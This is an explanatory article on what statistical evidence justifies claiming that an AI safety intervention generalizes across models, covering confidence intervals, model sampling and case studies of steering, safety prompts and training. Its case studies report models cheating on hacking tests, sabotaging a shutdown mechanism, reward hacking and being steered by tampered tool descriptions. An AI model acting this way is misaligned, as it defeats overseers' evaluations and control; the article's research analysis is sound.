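# What evidence justifies claiming that a safety intervention generalizes across AI models

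## What a claim of generalization says

A safety intervention is a deliberate change meant to make an AI model safer. Developers can intervene by training the model further, adding instructions to its system prompt (the standing text a model receives before any user's message), filtering its inputs or outputs, or editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers usually test an intervention on a few models and then describe it as working on AI models in general. Nobody has tested most of the models that this description covers, yet readers care about those models because they want to know what the intervention will do in the model they run or in one released next year.

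Social scientists call the same problem external validity, which concerns whether an effect found in one study holds for other people, treatments and settings. It takes an unusual form in AI research. Psychologists struggle to recruit participants and can ask each one only a limited number of questions, whereas AI researchers can easily ask every model thousands of questions but have few models to test, many of them closely related. AI studies therefore tend to measure a small number of models very precisely.

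### The effect in one model

The per-model effect is the change that an intervention causes in one model's rate of unsafe behavior. Researchers measure it by running the model in two experimental arms, one without the intervention and one with it. If the model acts unsafely on 56% of prompts without the intervention and 44% with it, the effect is 12 percentage points. A positive effect here means that the intervention made the model safer.

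Another set of prompts would have given a somewhat different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. This assumption makes it possible to calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, the gap between the estimate and the true value that comes from the random choice of questions. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two arms with separate prompts, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 310 prompts per arm and rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points and the difference has one of about 4. With 5,000 prompts per arm, about sixteen times as many, the difference has a standard error of 1 point. Published comparisons often lack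 this precision. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is frequently small enough to be explained by sampling error.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If a team repeated the experiment many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the results are consistent with the intervention having no effect in that model.

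The simple formula can give a standard error that is too large or too small. When both arms use the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing the arms prompt by prompt, which reduces the standard error as long as prompts that are hard in one arm tend to be hard in the other. When prompts come in related groups, the formula gives too small a standard error. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the grouping.

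The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. A team adds the same safety instruction, word for word, to the system prompts of four models and measures the rate of unsafe actions. The instruction cuts the rate by 12, 6, 15 and 9 percentage points. In version A, the team uses about 310 prompts per arm, so each effect has a standard error of 4 points. In version B, it uses about 5,000 per arm, so each standard error is 1 point. In both versions, rates are near 50% and the arms use separate prompts.

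| Model | Effect (points) | 95% interval, version A | 95% interval, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 4.2 to 19.8 | 10.0 to 14.0 |
| Model 2 | 6 | −1.8 to 13.8 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Model 3 | 15 | 7.2 to 22.8 | 13.0 to 17.0 |
| Model 4 | 9 | 1.2 to 16.8 | 7.0 to 11.0 |

### Prompts are one sample and models are another

Each interval in the table shows how much an estimate might have changed if the team had drawn other prompts for the same model. It does not account for the choice of models. The effects in version B would hardly change with 5,000 new prompts, but four new models could give quite different effects.

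Psychologists ran into this problem when they studied words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a thought experiment that Clark used in 1973. Two experimenters want to know whether people do a task better with nouns than with verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests some people on them, and draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. But each has tested only particular words, and a calculation that allows only for differences between people cannot support a conclusion about other words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A study that puts thousands of prompts to four models and concludes something about models in general commits the same fallacy, with models in place of the words and prompts in place of the people.

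Evaluators have begun to make this distinction explicit for questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the latter have wider uncertainty intervals. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. A researcher can likewise make a claim about the models tested or about a wider population of models, and the broader claim carries more uncertainty.

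*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed its six models first as a fixed set and then as a sample from a broader population of architectures, and acknowledged that six models give a very imprecise estimate of how much models vary. Even the second analysis is not enough to support a safety claim. It allowed baseline rates to differ between models but assumed that the experimental manipulation had the same effect in all of them, which is what is in doubt for a safety intervention.

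*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats the model as the unit of analysis in comparisons across models. When a study has very few models, fewer than five for instance, Lin recommends that researchers treat the results as essentially descriptive, flag any further inference as highly tentative, and not generalize beyond the models they tested. This advice applies to the four-model example whether it uses 310 prompts or 5,000.

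### Four claims of rising strength

"It generalizes" can stand for any of these:

1. The intervention worked on these models.
2. It works on average over models of this kind.
3. It will work on the next model of this kind.
4. It will work on future or more capable models.

Intervals like those in the table are enough to support a claim about the tested models alone. A claim about an average must also specify the population of models it covers. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that edits a model's weights to strengthen its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and described the benefits as holding across "diverse architectures". The main test used nine models with ordinary safety training. Seven of them belong to the Llama or Qwen series, and the largest of the nine has 14 billion parameters. These models could represent small open-weight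 chat models, but the results provide no evidence about large commercial models.

An intervention can also help on average and still do harm in the next case. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied methods that train models toward consistent answers, using models with known faults. One variant cut reward hacking, the exploiting of flaws in how a task is scored, by 27.7 points on average, the best result of any variant. But the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking got worse in roughly 20% of runs. These results vary across training runs rather than across models, but the same reasoning applies to both. What to expect from the next model depends on the average effect and on how much the true effect varies between models, which statisticians express as the between-model standard deviation.

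A claim about future or more capable models goes further still, because today's models are not a random sample of future ones. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, states the general principle that more ambitious claims need more evidence. The paper also warns that a finding in GPT-4 does not automatically hold in LLaMA or Claude, even though those models are from roughly the same period.

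### Same direction, sufficient size, same size

A claim of generalization also has to specify what stays constant from model to model. It may be only the direction of the effect, so that the intervention makes each model safer by some amount. It may be a minimum effect, such as a gain of at least 5 points in every model. Or it may be the size of the effect, so that the result measured in one model can be used as an estimate for another.

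The refusal method of Abu Shairah and colleagues raised the rate of refusing harmful requests in all nine models, so the observed effect always had the same direction, but its size varied widely. The gains ran from 0.2 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, which already refused 99.8% of the requests and could gain no more, to 18.2 points in Yi-6B. On a test of 550 harmful instructions, that is one additional refusal in Llama-2-7B and a hundred in Yi-6B. A claim that the method has the same size of effect in every model would therefore be false, and a claim that it adds at least 5 points would fail in five of the nine.

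Part of that spread comes from the choice of unit. The gains in Yi-6B and Gemma-2B differ by a factor of twelve when measured in points. But the method eliminated similar shares of their previous failures to refuse, about 97% in Yi-6B and nearly 90% in Gemma-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it eliminated only about half. Anyone who claims "the same effect" across models should therefore name the unit.

An intervention can also have opposite effects in different models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often models call a web-retrieval tool in response to a harmful request. One safety prompt lowered that rate from 88.9% to 75.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and raised it from 67.2% to 82.4% in Qwen-2.5-3B. The average of the two effects is close to zero, even though the rate changed by more than 13 percentage points in each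 model.

A claim that the intervention helps requires data that rule out both no effect and harm. If the claim is that it helps by at least a given amount, the data must rule out anything smaller, which takes more prompts or a larger effect. A claim that the effect is the same across models is usually the hardest to support, because the data must rule out any difference large enough to matter, and researchers must set that margin before looking at the results. Showing the direction of the effect is often the realistic goal. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* preferred to summarize results by how consistently the sign held, since the variation between runs often exceeded the average effect.

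### What the researchers carry from one model to the next

Teams that report that an intervention transferred can mean different things by "intervention". One may have reused the same object, such as a particular prompt or activation vector. Another may have reused a procedure and refitted it to each model. A third may have found only a qualitative pattern that held in every model and might inspire different interventions in each.

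*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) contains all of these. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly in general. The qualitative finding is that some training examples contribute much more to this than others. The recipe is to score the examples by their influence on a given model and remove the top 20%. In ten further models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, removing the top 20% left the model less misaligned than removing the bottom 20% did. The object would be the ranking computed on one model and applied to another, but rankings from different models agreed only partially. Even two training runs of the same model gave influence scores that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

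Recipes that work on activations nearly always need refitting for each new model. Abu Shairah and colleagues took 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the average activations on the harmless ones from those on the harmful ones, and wrote the resulting direction into the model's weights. They computed the direction separately for each model and chose the layer by its results on a validation set. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes activation capping, which keeps a model's activations from drifting too far from its normal assistant persona, and sets the limit from the distribution of each target model's own activations. Such a limit may not carry over even within one model, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

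Tuning an intervention separately on each model weakens the claim that the intervention itself generalizes. Suppose a team searches for the best safety prompt separately in four models and reports a gain in all four. It has tested the search four times, but each prompt only once, on the model it was tuned for. The team hasn't tested whether any of those prompts works in a fifth model. Its results support only the claim that the search works, for people who have the data and access to run it again. If the team also measured the gains on the same inputs it used for tuning, those gains will be too high.

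Studies of prompts for ordinary tasks give an idea of how much the fit between prompt and model matters. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) condensed the reasoning of four models into advisory prompts and gave each model either its own prompt or another model's. A model's own prompt raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and another model's raised it by 1.3. On one of the four tasks, a model's own prompt raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while other models' prompts lowered it by 0.7. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average change of −1.4% when models received system prompts optimized for other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found better results, with reuse across models helping in 31 of 49 cases, hurting in 16 and changing nothing in two.

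None of those prompts was about safety, and a safety prompt can carry over better. *AEGIS* (2025) tuned prompts to defend against prompt injection (hostile instructions inserted into the text that a model reads) using only GPT-4.1-mini, where the share of attacks detected rose from 8% to 84%. The same prompts, unmodified, raised detection from 1% to 15% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 62% to 98% on Gemini-2.5-flash and from 4% to 39% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. These results, from models not used in the tuning, are decent evidence that the object carries over in direction. They don't support a claim of same size, and a user of GPT-4.1-nano would still miss 85% of the attacks.

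Activation vectors also have a counterexample. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) learned a safety direction in a language model and transferred it to image and video generators. It found that the direction consistently reduced the success of attacks, often as effectively as one learned in the generator itself. The transfer included a step to align the two models' representations, so it falls between reusing a fixed direction and learning a new one for each model.

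## What happened when interventions were tried on more models

Researchers sometimes take an intervention that worked in a few models and test it in many more. Some interventions have turned out to work mainly in the models their inventors chose. Others have helped in nearly every model, though by widely varying amounts.

### Steering methods

Steering methods change a model's behavior by using or altering its activations as it runs, without retraining it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used far fewer models.

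One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make models more factual. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can also read provisional probabilities from earlier layers. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones and favors the tokens whose probability grew most between that layer and the last. If the later layers add factual knowledge, the probability of a correct answer should grow more than that of an answer that only sounds plausible.

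The original DoLa study reported results only for Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models and measured accuracy on two tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and in FACTOR the model has to pick the factual continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA without DoLa (%) | TruthfulQA with DoLa (%) | Change (points) | Change on FACTOR (points) |
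|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | +6 | +5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | +3 | −3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 0 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | −2 | −1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | −3 | −1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | −5 | 0 |

The largest gain is in the model family that the original study used. Over all ten models, the average change on TruthfulQA is −0.1 points. These figures are favorable to the method, because Da Silva and colleagues searched for good settings in each model and reported the best-scoring ones. The gain in Llama 1 was also smaller than first reported. The original scoring had left out a normalization step, so the length of an answer could affect its score. After the correction, the score on a version of TruthfulQA that allows several correct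 answers rose from 41% to 52%, not to 64% as published.

Da Silva and colleagues suspect DoLa fails because it assumes factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers and found that both stay low, then jump at the same layer. Comparing with an early layer therefore gives little information about which answer is right.

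The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress several worked examples of a task into one vector. Inserting the vector should make a model do the task without seeing the examples. The 36 models attempted 11 simple tasks, such as translating words and naming capitals, and the results again varied widely. Across the three methods, several model families showed no gain or got worse even after extensive tuning.

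These results undermine any claim that the methods will work in the next model, and for DoLa they also undermine the claim that it works on average. But the models are old, all of them are open, and most of the tasks have little to do with safety. The study shows how misleading a result from one model family can be, but it doesn't show how often steering fails in current models.

A more recent steering method did better. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied how readily an assistant acts on claims it cannot check. They wrote pairs of replies to the same request, one relying on the user's unverified claim and the other completing the request without relying on it. They learned one steering vector for each layer of a model from 1,800 such pairs. Applying the vectors with a negative sign makes the model less trusting.

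They did this in six models, two sizes each from the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families. Lowering trust reduced harmful behavior in all six models on three safety benchmarks, which cover harmful requests from users, prompt injection, and scenarios where the model learns that its company is about to replace it. In Llama-3.1-70B, the score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 33.6% to 7.1%. Those figures come from the stronger of two settings, which also made the models, especially the Olmo ones, worse at harmless tasks. At the moderate setting, average scores on four tests of general ability stayed within 2.7 points of normal.

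This is good evidence that the direction of the effect holds across three families, and the benchmarks were quite unlike the everyday conversations used for training. Lasnier and colleagues learned new vectors for each model, so only the method carried over. They also let training determine how much each layer contributes, whereas DoLa relies on an assumption about what the layers do. This may partly explain why their method held up better, although the two studies differ in many other ways. The method also has to specify where to apply the vectors, because steering reduced prompt injections only when the team steered the text returned by tools as well as the user's messages.

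### Safety prompts

Prompts are easier to test on many models because every model can be given the same wording. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 245 test cases in which a model uses real external tools while an attacker interferes. In one case, the user asks who holds Johnson & Johnson shares, and a tampered tool description switches the query to Tesla. The team tested nine proprietary and four open models with and without a safety prompt that instructed them to refuse malicious requests, stop when an operation looked suspicious, and err on the side of caution.

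The average attack success rate barely changed, from 39.88% without the prompt to 38.65% with it. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 29% of the time (p = 0.29).

The success rate of attacks fell in seven models, including by 8.98 points in o4-mini, 2.86 in Grok-4 and 0.81 in GPT-4o. It rose in six, most of all in Kimi-K2, by 5.30 points. The smallest rise, 0.01 points in Claude-3.7-Sonnet, amounts to less than one case in 245. Most of these changes are small compared with the sampling error. If the two arms were separate samples of 245 cases with rates near 40%, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, and even the change in o4-mini is only about twice that. The true standard error may be somewhat lower because both arms used the same cases.

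Zong and colleagues noticed that seven of the nine proprietary models had improved and that all four open models had got worse. They concluded that the prompt helps most proprietary models and either does nothing for open ones or harms them. If improvement had nothing to do with whether a model is open, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.021).

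That overstates the evidence. The team chose this split after seeing the results, and other splits fit at least as well. By elimination, the two proprietary models that failed to improve are both Claude models. Every model from OpenAI, Google and xAI improved, and no model from any other developer did, so the difference could depend on the developer rather than on whether the model is open. The test also treats the 13 models as independent, although four of them come from OpenAI. The result is fragile too, because p would have been 0.22 if just one of the open models had improved. The split is a reasonable hypothesis for a new study with new models, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify telling users of open models to avoid safety prompts.

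The prompt's effect varied by type of attack. It reduced the success of attacks that get a model to run malicious code by 21.5 points on average. Eleven of the 13 models improved, including all four open ones. The other two, GPT-5 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, had no room to improve because they had resisted all of these attacks without the prompt. Each model faced only ten such attacks, and this was the best result among 20 attack types, but it remains significant after a correction for 20 comparisons (p = 0.0016 before the correction, about 0.03 after it). The prompt backfired against malicious tools whose names resemble those of trusted tools, raising the attack success rate by 9.4 points. Nine models got worse and two improved. The study therefore gives some support, in models from eight developers, to the claim that the prompt protects agents against malicious code, but it can't support the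 broader claim that the prompt makes agents safer.

A prompt against cheating was a much clearer success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers 23 hacking challenges, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a system to find a hidden piece of text. Many models cheated by searching the web for published solutions or looking for the answer in the test's own files. The team compared three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a plain instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and a strict one that listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would count as failure. They wrote the prompts by hand, did not tune them to any model, and used the same wording for every model.

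With the strict prompt, the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. It fell in 19 models, stayed the same in three and rose in none. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1, never cheated even without the strict prompt.

| Developer | Models | Cheating without prompt (%) | Cheating with strict prompt (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 44.2 | 6.5 | 37.7 |
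| Zhipu | 2 | 30.4 | 4.3 | 26.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 33.3 | 8.7 | 24.6 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 32.6 | 12.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 17.4 | 1.4 | 16.0 |
| Google | 2 | 21.7 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| xAI | 2 | 37.0 | 23.9 | 13.1 |

Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so 22 models are not 22 independent tests. The result still holds if each developer counts only once, because the average fell for all seven developers. If the prompt had no effect, all seven averages would move in the same direction about once in 64 times.

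The size of the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without the prompt and on none with it, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% in all three conditions. Some of this variation is noise, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance. Fourteen models, from every developer except xAI, improved by more than that.

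The plain instruction was less reliable. Cheating fell in 16 of the 21 models with valid results, stayed the same in four, and rose from 7 tasks to 16 in Gemini 3 Flash. That run had unusually long sessions, and the increase is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, Kouremetis and colleagues advise evaluators to test such a prompt on each model rather than assume it will work.

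The fall in cheating is limited evidence of improved safety, for two reasons. Without an instruction, the models were free to search the web, so part of the effect is that models follow a rule once they have one. The strict prompt also reduced only one of the two kinds of cheating. The number of tasks with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number on which a model probed the test's own files rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this only when given the prompt. As with the safety prompt of Zong and colleagues, whether the intervention generalizes depends on which unsafe behavior is counted.

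An explicit instruction may not be enough to prevent some behaviors. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models a simple task in an environment with a mechanism that could shut them down before they finished. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism. A stronger or clearer instruction to allow the shutdown changed how often this happened, but the models differed substantially. Some sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere with it.

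The 95% interval around that figure runs from 96% to 98%, but it applies only to one model under one prompt. Even 100,000 trials provide little evidence about a fourteenth model.

One result did have a consistent direction across models. They were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, and it matters in practice because developers normally put their standing rules in the system prompt. The consistency is a reason to expect the same direction in similar models, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular new model will allow the shutdown, because that depends on how strongly the model resists in the first place.

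### Trained interventions

Training costs more than changing a prompt, and researchers usually try trained interventions on fewer models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used seven open-weight models from four developers, a fairly large set for this kind of work. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute first trained specific faults into these models and then tried to remove them. One of their methods trains a model so that its activations on a prompt containing a cue that invites bad behavior match its activations on the same prompt without the cue.

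The method reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55.2 points on average, and emergent misalignment in 19 of 20 runs, by 17.2 points on average. But it reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, in only 2 of 20 runs, and made it 18.8 points worse on average. The researchers' explanation is that their models already agreed with mistaken users before the training, so the method often copied this fault from one prompt to the other. In earlier work on ordinary models, whose answers without the cue were usually sound, the method had reinforced good behavior.

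The model's earlier training also mattered. Across the study's methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, which have had no training to follow instructions, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. A team that tested only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, even though both have the same developer and size. Size may matter too. In exploratory runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased reward hacking, the fault it had reduced most in smaller models. The researchers did only one run per condition at that size, so this result is tentative.

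Training that has nothing to do with safety can also make some models more willing to comply with harmful requests and others less willing. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into various languages, and then tested them with 440 harmful requests. Gemma-3-1B often became twice as willing to comply. Qwen3-0.6B became less willing after training in every language except Chinese, though perhaps only because the training had damaged it, as it also answered fewer harmless requests. Results also differed within the same model family. The larger Gemma model hardly changed after training in English, and after training in other languages it generally complied less with harmful requests in English. The effect of how researchers pose a question can also depend on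 the model, as *SameFact* (2026) found when it presented the same safety facts to six models through different interfaces. If the same harmless data can make one model more dangerous and another more cautious, a team cannot assume that safety data that helped one model will help another.

Anti-scheming training aims to stop models from secretly acting against the wishes of their developers or users. It has been influential, though the evidence for it is much narrower. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested it on two models, both made by OpenAI. Success in both would show that the procedure can work on more than one model built with OpenAI's methods, but not whether it works on models that other companies build.

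### General claims that rest on two added models

Many papers study one model closely and then repeat the main experiment in two others. This check is useful because a clear failure in either model would refute a claim that the effect is universal, though success in both would be much weaker evidence for that claim.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents a method for training on data that contain bad behavior. During training, researchers add a system prompt that asks for the behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They then remove the prompt, and the model shows less of the behavior than after ordinary training on the same data. The method greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini and in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and the paper concludes that it "works across multiple model families". This is true of the families tested, but results from two models are not enough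 to show that the method works across model families in general.

In a later study, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained with one inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without it. But some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate significantly, including one that asked the model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. With a different inoculation prompt, the rate was 2% when the test used no system prompt and rose to 13% with some system prompts. Replications on more models would have missed this if they had all used the same test conditions.

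In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents under pressure to take part in coercive behavior, and gave some or all of them a short set of safety instructions. Fukui then measured "collective pathology" with an index calculated from sexual language, protective language and the agents' private monologue. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations when the agents spoke English but raised it by 0.77 when they spoke Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

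Fukui then repeated the experiment in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten runs per condition. In English, the index fell by 1.21 standard deviations in GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.012). In the Qwen model it fell by 0.62, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.64 to a rise of 0.21 (p = 0.17). In Japanese, neither model showed a clear change. Fukui concluded that the benefit in English is "model-general" and that the harm in Japanese is specific to Llama.

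Agreement in direction is weak evidence with so few models. If the instructions had no effect in the two added models, both would still match the direction of Llama's result by chance one time in four. The GPT-4o-mini result is stronger evidence than agreement in direction alone, but the Qwen result adds little.

The instructions also may not have worked as intended. Fukui had planned to check that they increased the agents' protective language by a factor of more than 1.2. Llama passed this check easily. The two added models failed it in both languages, and GPT-4o-mini's protective language in Japanese fell to 0.74 times its former level. Fukui accepts that the instructions may not have influenced these models at all, though he thinks the fall in the English index suggests some effect.

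The choice of models is another problem. In a pilot before the main experiment, a larger Qwen model failed the same check, and Fukui replaced it with one that passed. He documented the change before collecting the main data, and it is reasonable not to spend money on an experiment whose manipulation seems not to work. But a model that does not respond to the instructions would count against a claim of generality, and dropping it makes the remaining models look more alike than the wider population may be. The English result is therefore a clear benefit in two models and an uncertain one in a third, after Fukui excluded a fourth in which the instructions had shown no sign of working.

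## Why overlapping confidence intervals do not show that effects agree

Overlapping 95% confidence intervals do not show that an intervention worked about equally well in several models, although checking for overlap is a quick way to compare its effects. In version A of the four-model example, every interval contains the range from 7.2 to 13.8 points, but the instruction's estimated effects run from 6 to 15 points.

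Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that an intervention's effects on different models agree, because two effects can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. And a study that finds no significant difference may have used too few prompts to detect one.

### Overlap can hide a significant difference

Suppose the team repeats the example with 800 prompts per arm and separate prompts for each model, so that each effect has a standard error of 2.5 points. The estimated effects are still 6 points for Model 2 and 15 points for Model 3. Their intervals, 1.1 to 10.9 and 10.1 to 19.9, overlap slightly.

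The difference between the effects is nevertheless statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The standard errors of two effects combine in the same way as those of two arms, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 9-point difference is 2.55 times its standard error (z = 2.55, p = 0.01), and its 95% interval, 2.1 to 15.9 points, excludes zero.

The two methods disagree because they compare the difference with different quantities. Let d be the size of the difference and s₁ and s₂ the two standard errors. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its estimate, so the intervals overlap when

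d < 1.96(s₁ + s₂)

whereas the difference is significant when

d > 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²).

The sum s₁ + s₂ is larger than √(s₁² + s₂²) because its square contains an additional 2s₁s₂. Adding the standard errors would be correct only if the sampling errors always pushed the two estimates in opposite directions. Independent errors often push both estimates the same way, so they partly cancel in the difference. If both standard errors are 2.5 points, a difference of 6.9 to 9.8 points is significant even though the 95% intervals overlap.

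*On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) shows that if the 95% intervals of two independent estimates don't overlap, the difference is significant, but if they do overlap, it may or may not be. Checking for overlap therefore misses more real differences than testing the difference directly. If the true effects were 6 and 15 points, each estimated with a standard error of 2.5, the direct test would detect the difference 72% of the time and the overlap check only 41%.

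Confidence intervals can also overlap when an intervention has an effect within a single model. *Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance* (Yasenov, 2022) works through an example from Schenker and Gentleman with rates of 56% and 44%. If these were rates of unsafe behavior in two arms of 200 prompts each, the intervals would run from 49% to 63% and from 37% to 51%. These overlap, but the interval for the difference between the rates runs from 2 to 22 points, which excludes zero.

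### The 83% rule

Checking whether intervals overlap is a more accurate test when the intervals are narrower. When the standard errors are equal, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard errors. Intervals that extend half that distance, 1.39 standard errors, either side of the estimate will just touch at this threshold, and their confidence level is about 83%. In the example with 800 prompts per arm, the 83% intervals run from 2.5 to 9.5 and from 11.5 to 18.5, and the gap between them correctly indicates a significant difference. *Contrasting Diversity Values* (MacGregor-Fors and Payton, 2013) found in simulations that 84% intervals work about as well for one common type of asymmetric interval.

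The exact level depends on the two standard errors, and is about 89% when one is four times the other. In *Inference by eye*, Cumming (2008) also warns that readers will probably mistake 83% intervals for 95% ones. He prefers to keep 95% intervals and judge how much they overlap. If the overlap is no more than about half the average margin of error, p is about 0.05 or less. If the intervals only touch, p is about 0.01 or less. This rule is accurate enough when each sample has at least ten observations and neither interval is more than twice as wide as the other.

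Both rules apply to a single comparison of independent estimates. Four models allow six comparisons, and Models 2 and 3 are the pair with the smallest and largest effects. If a team picks the most extreme pair after seeing the results, p is too small, because chance produces large differences more often when the pair is chosen this way. The simplest correction multiplies p by the number of possible comparisons, which raises it from 0.011 to about 0.07 in the example with 800 prompts. The evidence that the two models differ is then only suggestive. In version B, with 5,000 prompts per arm, the same difference is more than six times its standard error and remains clearly significant after the correction.

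### Failing to find a difference is not finding agreement

In version A, the effects of 6 and 15 points each have a standard error of 4, so the 9-point difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 20 points. The true effects could be equal, or the instruction could work 20 points better in Model 3 than in Model 2. This result justifies reporting "no significant difference between models" but not "the same effect in both models".

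Medical researchers have made this mistake when comparing treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by an amount that mattered. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective, even though the 95% interval allowed for differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

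Overlap is a particularly bad test of agreement because collecting less data makes a study more likely to pass. Suppose the true effects on two models are 6 and 15 points, a difference of 9. The table gives the chance that their 95% intervals overlap, again assuming rates near 50% and separate prompts.

| Prompts per arm | Standard error of each effect (points) | Chance that the intervals overlap | Typical 95% interval for the difference (points) |
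|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 98% | −19 to 37 |
| 310 | 4 | 88% | −2 to 20 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 59% | 2 to 16 |
| 5,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | 6 to 12 |

With 50 prompts per arm, the team would almost certainly see overlapping intervals and could call the effect consistent, even though with 5,000 it would almost certainly find that the models differ.

A study large enough to show that an intervention works is often too small to compare its effects between models. By the standard sample-size formula, which Miller recommends for evaluations, a team needs about 390 prompts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect in one model. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effects in two models, it needs about 3,100 per arm. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts, and the number doubles again because both effects have sampling error. Most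 studies sized to detect an effect will therefore find no significant difference between models, even when there is one that matters.

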